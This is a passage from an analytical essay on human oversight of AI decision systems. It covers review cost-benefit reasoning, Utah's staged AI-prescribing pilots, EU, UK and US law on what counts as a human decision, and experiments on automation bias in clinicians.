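| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
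| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

At high risk, the AI only supports a person who makes the decision and can suspend the system. At medium to medium-high risk, a person must approve each output. At low to medium risk, the AI acts alone while people watch for anomalies. Kandikatla and Radeljić give three examples. Bank lending has high influence and high consequence, so a loan officer decides. A system that predicts which students will drop out has high influence and medium consequence, so a counsellor or teacher reviews each prediction before acting. Appointment scheduling has medium influence and low consequence, so the AI does it alone under supervision.

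Their consequence rating includes the chance of detecting an error before it does harm. The FDA mentions this factor only in a footnote, as something that certain other risk tools count. Including it is an improvement, but it can assign more human review where review will achieve little. An error that is hard to detect raises the rating, and a higher rating assigns more review, even if the error is hard to detect because reviewers can't see it. Neither grid separately rates the number of people affected, reversibility or the chance that many outputs fail together.

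A person also isn't always quick enough. Kandikatla and Radeljić say that collision avoidance in a self-driving car needs either human confirmation or strict human authority, although they acknowledge elsewhere that review can cause harmful delays in emergencies. When a car is about to hit a cyclist, there is no time for confirmation. The harm from waiting belongs in the formula's r, and here it would outweigh any benefit from the check.

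Gaube and colleagues use a framework that covers whether reviewers have the right information, can notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly, and have the skill and authority to step in. It also covers the effort, delay and new mistakes that an intervention would bring. These factors determine c, o and r, whereas the grids mostly estimate L. When Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to a hiring system, they found that it had two official overseers and that responsibility could fall between them, a problem that a rating of the system's risk would not have exposed.

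### How much the guesses matter

One objection is that such schemes turn guesses into official-looking categories. The FDA acknowledges that rating a model takes expertise and judgment, and Kandikatla and Radeljić's paper shows how unstable the results can be. In the general discussion, they write that credit approval typically requires a person to approve the AI's output, which is their middle level of oversight, but in the worked example they put bank lending at the highest level. "Medium" risk also falls within the ranges for two levels, so an organisation could use that rating to justify either having a person approve every output or merely watching for anomalies.

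The dollar figures in the welfare example are guesses too, but an office can use a calculation to check which guesses matter. A small change in the error rate can reverse the decision to review everything or nothing. Reviewing everything fails the test at an error rate of 2% and passes at 2.2%, and few offices know their error rate that precisely.

Reviewing the riskiest fifth is a much safer choice. If one number changes and the others stay fixed, reviewing that fifth still beats no review as long as the catch rate is above about 15%, the wrongful override rate is below about 5%, or the loss is above about $390. At a catch rate of 60%, the office needs little skill at finding the risky cases, because the selected fifth needs to contain only about 21% of the errors, barely more than a random fifth would. At a catch rate of 25%, it needs to contain half of them, so an office with weak reviewers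 depends much more on choosing the right cases.

The objection is therefore strong against a scheme that reports only a category, and weaker against one that shows its numbers and how far they can move before the decision changes. An office can also replace some guesses with measurements, estimating e and o by having specialists recheck a random sample of cases, and c by inserting known errors into the reviewers' work. L is harder to estimate because someone must decide how to value an eviction or a missed diagnosis, and that person may have an interest in a low figure. The FDA partly guards against this by encouraging companies to discuss their risk rating with the agency early.

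### Letting the AI approve but never reject

Sometimes an organisation can't quantify either kind of error but knows which is worse. It can then use *asymmetric authority*, in which the AI may take one action by itself but needs a person for the opposite one. In a welfare office, the AI could approve a claim or queue it for a caseworker, but never reject it.

Suppose a wrongful rejection costs $5,000 and a wrongful approval costs $500, with the other numbers as before. Reviewing a proposed rejection has an average benefit of $60 and costs about $20, because a reviewer who wrongly overrides it causes only a $500 loss. Reviewing a proposed approval has a benefit of $6 and costs $64, because reviewers occasionally turn a correct approval into a wrongful rejection. Reviewing approvals as well as rejections, as a precaution, would therefore hurt the claimants that review is meant to protect.

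*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies part of this idea to software for distributing humanitarian aid. The software ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but it is not allowed to reject anyone, and a person makes the final judgment. Nowak advises caution because software that weighs only cost-effectiveness may leave out the most vulnerable, and because people tend to favour their own group. Existing systems also miss many of the people they should reach, which adds to the concern. In a rural evaluation, Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile phone data to find the poorest 29% of households, missed 53% of those it should have reached. Older methods missed at least 44% in each of 42 poverty programmes across 25 countries.

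Nowak has so far trained AllotNet only on an artificial population. In three of four real household surveys, its scores agreed fairly well with a standard measure of food consumption, but that measure is one of the model's inputs, and the comparison did not test whether the rule against rejection protects anyone. The rule can also fail when money is short. A household near the bottom of the queue may get nothing because the budget runs out before anyone reviews its file, which in effect rejects it without a human decision. To prevent this, an aid agency could require a person to decide every queued case by a deadline, or have staff review a random selection from the bottom of the list.

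Whether an action needs human approval depends on the harm it could cause. In the FDA's drug trial, sending someone home is the dangerous step. A safer design would let the model keep participants in hospital on its own but require a doctor's approval to send anyone home. For prescriptions, too, approval is often the riskier action, and Utah has chosen to gradually give AI systems the power to approve them.

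### Widening authority in stages

*Staged authority* starts with close review and relaxes it as evidence accumulates, so the organisation doesn't have to guess the system's error rate in advance. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

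The AI's output is a recommendation in the first stage and a decision from the 101st patient on, although a physician may still correct that decision. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft state bill that makes similar distinctions. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides, a "directive" one acts before a clinician reviews the action, and an "autonomous" one acts without meaningful review.

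The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the Nolla pilot to 12 months from launch unless the parties extend it, and states that the arrangement is not an endorsement. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the system is now prescribing.

Acne is a sensible place to try this because most harms from a skin treatment are mild, and patients can usually see a bad reaction and stop using the product. But 100 patients provide limited evidence. If physicians find no errors in 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That assumes the physicians notice every error. If they catch 60% of errors, the true rate could be nearly 5%, and if they catch 25%, nearly 12%. The first stage therefore tests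 the physicians as much as the AI, because a clean record could mean either that the AI makes few errors or that the physicians are approving everything.

The weekly samples in the last stage can find a shared fault, but perhaps not quickly. Suppose the AI handles 5% of patients wrongly because it misreads photographs of a certain skin type, and physicians check 20 prescriptions a week. They would have a 64% chance of including at least one such patient in the first week's sample, and a 95% chance within three weeks. A few weeks' delay may be acceptable for acne treatments, but not for a drug that could cause permanent damage within days.

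Utah had already used a similar design for Doctronic's AI system, which renews existing prescriptions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the system can act alone, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. Counting each drug class separately is a strength because good results with one kind of drug are weak evidence about another.

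In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend that pilot immediately. It complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or inadequate treatment for months or years. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, state officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly and consult practising specialists. Doctronic pointed to physician oversight of every prescription in the first phase. These safeguards work best against mistakes that show up quickly. The board's main medical worry is slow harm that neither patient nor physician notices. A renewal can look correct on the day a physician checks it even if the patient's renewals should have ended long before.

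Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects to the staging itself because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". A 10% sample does leave nine out of ten wrong renewals unexamined, so it protects future patients more than current ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the risk exposure. For rare, mild and reversible errors, continuous review may not be worth the effort and may cause mistakes of its own. Early good results are a poor reason to stop checking for severe errors that nobody would otherwise notice.

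Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, so the question will soon matter for more than acne and renewals. Staged authority also has to be reversible. If a company replaces its model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews are evidence only about the old model, and physicians should go back to approving every prescription until they have tested the new model.

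## What laws and regulators count as a human decision

Utah's draft bill would classify an AI system by whether it acts before or after a clinician decides. Other lawmakers have had to make a similar distinction, because some rules apply only when a machine makes the decision. An organisation could avoid these rules by calling the machine's output a recommendation, unless courts and regulators look at what happens in practice.

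### The credit score that was a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

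In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting a person at the end of the process. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman whose loan application was refused by a lender after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

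The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release about the case, refers to lenders giving the score "a determining role". According to the German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

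How SCHUFA labels its score doesn't determine whether the score counts as a decision under this test. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that a score's legal status depends mainly on how lenders behave. The same score could be a decision at one bank and ordinary information at another, and SCHUFA may not know which.

However, the test is hard to apply. The CJEU gave no figure for how much reliance is too much, and how often lenders follow the score is ambiguous evidence, though it is the most obvious kind. Suppose loan officers refuse 98% of applicants with poor scores. They may be following the score without thinking, or they may have read every file and found that the score was nearly always right. A regulator could tell the difference only from cases where the score conflicts with something else in the file, such as a recent pay rise. It would have to examine those cases or add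 test cases with known errors.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no *meaningful human involvement*. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). The Act does not define "meaningful", but it allows a minister to specify by regulation which arrangements count.

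The Act also makes it matter less whether a decision counts as human. Unless a decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as health records, a British organisation may generally automate it, provided it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender therefore has less reason than a German one to hire someone to click "accept", since it can automate openly. Open automation is more honest, but it leaves applicants dependent on an appeal they have to start themselves.

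### When software only prepares a decision

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, public benefits, credit, policing and the courts. Companies that supply such systems (*providers*) and organisations that use them (*deployers*) have extra duties. But Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", unless the system profiles people. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four ways to qualify: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work a person has finished, detecting patterns in past decisions if the system doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review, or doing preparatory work for an assessment.

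The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, says that a provider cannot keep a decision-support system out of the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement, even if a person makes the final choice. The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or is limited to improving finished work.

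The Commission's examples show that a system may do only limited work and still count as preparatory. Software for visa applications may convert scans into text, file documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It may not label a document "useful" or "less useful", because that is a judgment about the case. Software for public benefits may show an official the relevant legal provisions, but if it produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case", the Commission considers its role decisive rather than preparatory.

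Under this reading, a recommendation cannot count as mere preparation, even if a careful official reviews it. A provider also cannot avoid the rule by splitting a system into modules that each look harmless, because the European Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences individual decisions. In the general part of the draft, the Commission explains that a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them.

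These guidelines would not be binding even once final, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Providers also make the first assessment of whether they qualify, and they have an interest in the result.

American law on medical software gives the reviewer much more weight. Under a 2016 statute, software that makes recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, so the German mammography software would fail however carefully radiologists checked its alerts. The most relevant condition here is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA's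 guidance on clinical decision support recommends that companies explain the software's logic, data and validation results in plain language.

In its 2022 version of that guidance, the FDA said that software should offer clinicians a list of options, and that a single specific recommendation would normally make the software a device. Since January 2026, it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This conflicts in principle with the European Commission's position, which treats a specific recommendation as a reason for regulation, while the FDA now tolerates one if the clinician can check it. The two rules do not cover the same products, however, because EU medical devices become high-risk by a route to which the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply.

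The FDA's test usefully focuses on the evidence a reviewer gets. If software recommends a lower dose because of a kidney result, a doctor can open that result and the dosing guideline. But the FDA's test concerns what clinicians are able to do, and a busy doctor may never open either document. The test also works badly for a language model that writes a plausible explanation of its own answer, because the explanation helps only if it leads to a source the doctor can check separately.

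### What the AI Act requires of oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that stay in the high-risk category so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Paragraph 4 of the article lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column below applies them to the welfare office in the earlier example.

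| Item | What reviewers must be able to do | In a welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it often misjudges self-employed claimants, and notice a sudden jump in recommended refusals |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that they may accept its advice too readily |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 0.9 describes a group of cases and may be wrong for this claimant's circumstances |
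| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Keep paying a claimant whose benefits the system recommends stopping |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt it after a faulty update |

Item (a) combines real-time and systemic oversight, which usually need different people. It also depends on information the provider may not have. Punzi and colleagues describe companies that build and sell hiring software based on another firm's language model. These companies are responsible for complying with the Act, but they may be unable to get the technical details they need from the model's developer. Recruiters may then struggle to oversee the software.

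Of the items on the list, (d) comes closest to the freedom to reach a different result. Poland's employment advisers formally had that power, but often not in practice. Only the deployer can make it safe for staff to use an override button that the provider has built. Item (e) matters less for recommendations than for systems that act on their own.

Article 14 calls for effective oversight, but it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or require anyone to measure that share. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has an override button and a manual, but would need to run a test to find out whether reviewers catch errors.

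These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to delay them. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. One reason lawmakers gave for the delay was that technical standards were late. A system that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. By October only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

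The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Warning the reviewer

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that item (b) may be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The provider has to make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises at the deployer, where tiredness, workload, training and accountability all affect it. The provider controls little more than the interface and the instructions. A hospital could buy carefully designed software and then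 give each radiologist more scans than anyone can read attentively.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat item (b) as a duty to display a notice. They think the law should instead require measures that reduce the bias, and they want technical standards to refer to current research and to hold deployers accountable too. They also expect enforcement to be difficult, because a regulator has to know the right result to prove that a reviewer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows it. One bad decision is also weak evidence of bias, so the regulator would need a record of many.

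Warnings can also make reviewers too suspicious. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act names over-reliance but no other bias, so a provider may comply by encouraging people to reject outputs, including correct ones. In the welfare example, where both kinds of error cost $5,000 and 2% of outputs are wrong, overriding one more of every hundred correct outputs adds $49 to the average cost of a case. To offset that, the warning would have to raise the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch by 49 percentage points. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted some extra human error in order to keep machines from holding power. That choice is defensible, but claimants and patients bear the consequences of the errors.

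Wisconsin's courts have relied on written warnings since *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts reoffending by a secret method. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether or how long to imprison someone. Every report containing a score must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample and had not been validated for Wisconsin, that researchers have questioned whether it rates minority offenders too high, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The judge must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score.

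The warning gives judges grounds for distrusting scores in general. It does not help them tell whether one defendant's score is too high, and the secrecy of the method makes that almost impossible. Requiring separate reasons is a better safeguard, but a judge can find those reasons after the score has influenced the decision. A judge who has just read "high risk" may take a more serious view of an old conviction and then cite the conviction. Loomis's trial judge later said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, but nobody could check this. If the judge had written down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, it could have been compared with the final one.

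### Requiring an actual check

A few rules go further and require a person to do something specific before an output takes effect. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

If two people each catch 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 16% of false matches get past both, compared with 40% for one person. However, the two may well be comparing the same blurred image with the same photograph, so a stranger who looks very like the suspect is likely to fool both. In the worst case, the second person adds nothing. Working separately prevents them from copying each other but does not give them different evidence. Requiring one of them to check something other than the face, such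 as where the suspect was at the time, would come closer to validating the match.

The rule also has a large exception. EU or national law may drop the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation. The need for speed may justify the exception when police are looking for a kidnapped child, but the exception is much harder to defend when they have days to investigate.

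Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI that health insurers use to review treatment requests may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Because the ban does not include approvals, it resembles the asymmetric authority described earlier, in which an AI system may grant a request but never refuse one.

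SB 1120 is stronger than a general call for meaningful human involvement because it specifies evidence the reviewer must consider, much of it independent of the software. But it sets no minimum time for a review. If a doctor signs a denial after a few seconds, the patient or the regulator has to show that the doctor never considered the record. Insurers' logs of how long doctors had each file open would help them show this.

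### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

The legal scholar Ben Green believes that most such rules rest on a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms by creating a false sense of security, while agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm to the staff who were supposed to prevent it.

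Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

Experiments can test Green's first claim, which is about human performance. The second is harder to establish because it depends on what agencies would have done without the oversight rules. Some might have abandoned a bad algorithm, while others might have used it with no reviewer. The second claim is most convincing where adding a person exempts an organisation from other duties, as it can under GDPR Article 22. It is weaker for the AI Act, where adding a reviewer does not remove a system's high-risk status and providers must also meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management.

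The EDPS reaches similar conclusions about practice in its 2025 paper, though it says it is not interpreting the law. According to the paper, organisations wrongly assume that a system will meet only the conditions it was designed for, that it will hand unusual cases to a human, and that its output does not influence human judgment. They also wrongly assume that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, that staff have real authority to disagree, and that a human and a machine together do better than either alone.

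Under the SCHUFA judgment, having a person at the end of the process does not always make the decision human, and Article 14(4) acknowledges that outputs influence people's judgment. The law does less to secure reviewers' authority to override a system. The EDPS notes that staff may hesitate to do so because they fear the consequences if the system was right, and an override button does not remove that fear. An employer could reduce it by promising not to punish reasoned overrides, or by asking staff to justify acceptances as well. None of the rules described here requires an organisation to show that its reviewers and its system together do better than the system alone.

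A common reply to Green is that oversight also serves accountability and appeal. This is a good argument for appeals, which can also correct errors that routine review misses. A caseworker checking an output sees only what is in the file, but a claimant who appeals can bring new evidence, such as a hospital letter.

But the reply is a weaker defense of requiring a person to approve every output, because an agency can offer appeals and name a responsible official without that requirement. If it does require approval, the official who signed the original decision should not hear the appeal, since that person has a reason to defend it. Appeals also depend on people knowing what to challenge. SCHUFA told OQ her score but not what had gone into it, so she could dispute data she knew to be wrong but not the weight SCHUFA had given it.

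## Experiments in which the AI's recommendation is wrong

None of these laws requires anyone to measure how often a reviewer catches the AI's errors, but researchers can. They give professionals cases with known answers, each with an AI recommendation, make some of the recommendations wrong on purpose, and count how often the professionals reject those.

Such an experiment measures how often its participants catch the particular errors in the cases they are shown. It usually lasts an hour or two, and no patient depends on the result. Researchers therefore learn much less about a radiologist who has used the same software for a year, has come to trust it, and sees a wrong output perhaps once a week.

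### Two experiments from 2023

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing what a breast scan shows. Each scan came with a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

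Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Even the very experienced group therefore chose an incorrect category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group averaged more than 15 years of experience but had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher.

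The drop from 82% to 46% overstates the harm, because correct suggestions helped produce the 82%. The radiologists read no scans without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 scans they would have rated correctly unaided.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each one. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased lowered it by 11.3 points, and showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used made little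 difference. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

If these effects stayed the same in any mix of cases, AI advice would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about one prediction in five came from a biased model. Older patients would still be worse off if most of the biased predictions were about them.

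An AI can also mislead by flagging nothing. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, José Daniel Sánchez (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many errors, but the result supports the worry that the German software's "normal" tag makes radiologists less likely to find what the software missed.

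### Physicians trained to doubt the AI

Training reviewers to expect errors is an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes an experiment conducted in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and was free to consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o and ordinary reference material. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

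The physician Azra Bihorac describes one of the planted errors in an essay, *When you work with intelligent machines* (2026). A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse during the day. Her blood contains antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggests ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, and cites an electrical test of her muscles that isn't in the case file. A physician who looked for the test could have caught the error.

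Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, describes a planned comparison of the groups across cases, and the group given flawed advice still received sound advice on half of its cases. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases that contained them. Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

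The reasoning score gives points for three plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps, so it doesn't directly measure how often physicians caught the AI's errors. A physician could reject the AI's diagnosis and still lose points for repeating some of its false evidence. The trial also can't show how much the training helped, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. It does show that physicians can still be misled by the AI's errors after 20 hours of training.

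### An AI that becomes less reliable

A reviewer may also have to notice when a system that used to work well stops doing so. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Of the 48 participants, 18 (37.5%) were final-year medical students, although the paper describes the participants as physicians. Another 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced physicians.

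Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, looked at two visual displays of each, and classified it as normal or abnormal. The instructions stated that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, then five, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the displays also came from different recordings than the sounds, as an extra sign of malfunction.

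Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half recorded their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The second procedure is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think for themselves before they rely on an AI.

Overall accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the catch rate. Random guessing would have given 50%.

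Cognitive forcing did not help. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation had a final accuracy of 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. The first group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment, so the problem was that they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI disagree. The comparison between the groups is less certain because each had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. Using the paper's standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap runs from about −2 to 27 points. A large benefit from cognitive forcing in this task is therefore unlikely, though the result is only weak evidence of harm.

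After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. Eighteen (37.5%) reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who answered first became less confident in their unaided answers, although those answers were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgment instead of the AI's.

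Some deference was reasonable at first. If a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI is right in six out of seven disagreements. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, the physician is right in 73% of disagreements and should stop deferring. Participants had difficulty knowing when this had happened because they got no feedback on which answers were correct.

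How often they disagreed with the AI did give them a clue. The physician in this example would disagree with it in about 26% of cases when it was 90% accurate and in 80% when it was always wrong. One physician may not notice the difference over ten recordings, but a hospital that stores first answers could add up the disagreements of all its physicians. Cognitive forcing could therefore help a hospital detect a malfunction even if it does not improve the physicians' decisions.

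The paper proposes two possible definitions of successful oversight: the person and the AI together must do better than the AI alone, or they must do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI (81% against 90%). They must have rejected nearly 10% of its correct recommendations, or more if they caught any of its errors. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than unaided participants.

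Beating the AI is too easy a standard when the system is broken. In the last block, where the AI was wrong every time, a physician could meet it by classifying a single heart sound correctly. A better standard is doing at least as well as an unaided person, since patients should not be worse off because a hospital bought the software.

The decline was also faster than most real ones. Because all participants completed the blocks in the same order, the experiment cannot separate the effects of total failure, mismatched displays and time spent on the task. Participants also could not check the patient's vital signs or form a general impression of the patient, either of which might have exposed some of the errors.

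### When outcomes contradict the AI

Reviewers might correct themselves if they could see how their decisions turned out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 self-identified physicians recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, participants saw whether the patient had recovered.

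The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The 105 participants nevertheless treated 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

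In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 participants treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The participants' own choices made the labels look better than they were. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of "highly sensitive" patients and 48% of the others would be expected to recover, only because more of the first group got a working drug. To find out that the labels were wrong, a participant had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. A fraud unit can make the same mistake. If it mostly investigates people whom an algorithm flags, it will find most of its fraud cases among them, even if the flags are random.

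This cannot fully explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. But participants there would have seen about 16 recoveries after treatment among "highly sensitive" patients and only about eight among the others. People who count successes and overlook how many patients recover untreated can easily conclude that the drug works, and that it works better for the first group.

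Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been sensible. The participants knew nothing about the disease, and many probably assumed that somebody had validated the AI. This is a good defence of their early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

The experiments also do not show that people defer to AI in particular. Internet volunteers made the same mistake in an earlier version that did not describe the classification as AI-based. In another experiment that José Daniel Sánchez reviews, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. Part of what people call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice.

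### Whether planted errors give a realistic catch rate

| Experiment | Type of AI | How often it was wrong | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated | 12 of 40 cases, after 10 correct ones | 27 radiologists | 80–82% correct with right suggestions, 20–46% with wrong ones |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Real models, some deliberately biased | Biased model in 3 of 6 AI cases | 457 hospital clinicians | Accuracy 11.3 points below unaided level with the biased models |
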